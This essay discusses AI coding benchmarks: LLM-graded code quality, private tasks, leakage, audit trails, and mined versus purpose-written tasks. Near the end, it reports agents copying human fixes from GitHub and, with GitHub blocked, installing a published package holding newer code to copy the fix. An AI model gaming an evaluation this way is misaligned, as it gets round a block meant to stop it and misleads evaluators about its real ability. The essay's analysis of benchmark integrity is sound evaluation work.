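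Senior SWE-Bench also grades code quality, because tests can miss quality problems. Part of this grading is done by a panel of two models that compare each patch with the expert's solution and the project's conventions. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded refactoring in SWE Atlas, tests alone would have passed 60% to 80% of each model's work, but a model applying experts' checklists passed far less, often because the agent had left old code behind. However, a model's grades are less predictable than test results, and the reference solution may reflect one author's taste. Snorkel AI therefore rejects only work that scores 2 out of 5 or less.

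On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 produces working code in 61.8% of its attempts, and code that also meets the quality standards in 39.3%. GPT-6 Astra follows with 60% and 36.8%. The two models rank in the same order on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and Fable 5.1 is third on both benchmarks. This is some evidence that the order does not depend on one benchmark's grading, though the gap between the top two is small on both.

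As of July 2026, no agent had met the full standard on about half of the tasks. To check that the tasks were possible, the builders gave agents versions with extra hints, and agents then solved all but about five. This rules out most broken environments, but it does not show that the short instructions are sufficient, because the hints may supply information that the instructions lack. Having several engineers attempt the tasks from the short instructions alone would be a better test.

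### Private tasks and the audit trail

Both benchmarks keep some tasks private, 76 of 100 in ExpertCrowd-SWE and 50 of 100 in Senior SWE-Bench. The public tasks let outsiders examine the method. Snorkel AI chose the public and private halves of Senior SWE-Bench so that current models score about equally on both. If a later model does much better on the public half, it may have seen those tasks. But with 50 tasks in each half and scores around 40%, chance could produce a gap of up to about 19 points. Matching the halves should narrow that range somewhat, but the comparison will still miss modest leaks.

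The makers of FrontierCode do not plan to release any of its tasks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Some companies disclose even less about their internal benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI published scores on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it chose or checked the tasks.

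Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, which should include:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the builders did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its audits without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. With a list of those tasks, anyone could recalculate a model's score without them.

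A second score would still depend on who cleaned the tasks. *One to More, More to One* drops 113 of Pro's 731 public tasks and keeps 618. Dan and colleagues drop 89 and keep 642, many of them repaired. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 broken, which would leave 482. A score on "the clean part of Pro" could come from any of these sets, so the trail would have to list the tasks and give the reason for each removal.

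Publishing the tests' unstated requirements could also help future models memorise them. For public tasks, it is better to add those requirements to the instructions or discard the task. For private tasks, a company could publish only totals, such as the number of tasks whose tests require a name that the instructions don't give, but readers would have to trust its count. A record checked by an independent auditor would be more convincing.

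### Should tasks come from history or from an author?

OpenAI called for purpose-written benchmarks because people use issues and pull requests to work together, often through long discussions, so the description, code and tests may not match. Someone who writes a task from scratch can make these parts fit together, and people can oversee every stage.

New tasks also have no fix for an agent to look up. In an early round of repairs to Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the human fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Cutting off the internet also prevents such copying, but it doesn't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training.

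The main argument for mined tasks is that they take little human time to produce and are numerous. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or more than 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. Engineers spent a total of 404 hours reviewing every flagged task in Pro. Automated pipelines need even less human time per task, and SWE-rebench V2 has over 32,000 tasks.

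The number of tasks matters because results depend heavily on which ones a benchmark includes. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the choice of tasks adds an uncertainty of 3.3 to 5.5 points either way to each model's score, while rerunning the agents on the same tasks adds only 0.4 to 1.9. Halving the uncertainty from task choice would require about 400 tasks, up from 100. At FrontierCode's pace of 40 hours per task, writing the other 300 would take 12,000 hours. However, adding tasks would not correct errors in the tests.

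Mined tasks also come from changes that somebody needed, whether or not a model would find them difficult. People who write new tasks usually consider how models will perform on them. ExpertCrowd-SWE encourages its engineers to combine two kinds of work, such as improving speed and handling errors, because tasks with only one are usually too easy. The engineers try each task on Claude Opus 5, and the organisers then select for difficulty. This helps distinguish between strong models, but a score of 67.3% on such tasks is weak evidence of how much of an engineer's ordinary work a model could do. The 100 tasks also come from only 17 authors, whose habits may affect the results.

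Mined tasks are also a biased sample, because the rules on links, tests and installation exclude most pull requests. But those rules do not depend on what current models can solve, so they are less likely to produce a benchmark tailored to the weaknesses of one generation of models.

New graders can also be strict about implementation. One FrontierCode task requires the agent to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings, and to use it for every warning in the program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the patch failed because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably refuse to merge this code, even though a user who only wanted the warnings to appear would see nothing wrong. Whether the verdict is an error therefore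 depends on whether the benchmark is presented as a test of working code or of code that a maintainer would merge.

Builders can also take the change from a project's history and write only the grader from scratch, as Senior SWE-Bench does. The change still comes from real work, but the tests need not be the ones its author wrote to check a single fix. This addresses much of OpenAI's complaint about pull-request tests, but not contamination, because the original fix is still public. Agents have already exploited this. Even with GitHub blocked, an agent can install a published package that contains the project's newer code, unpack it and copy the fix.
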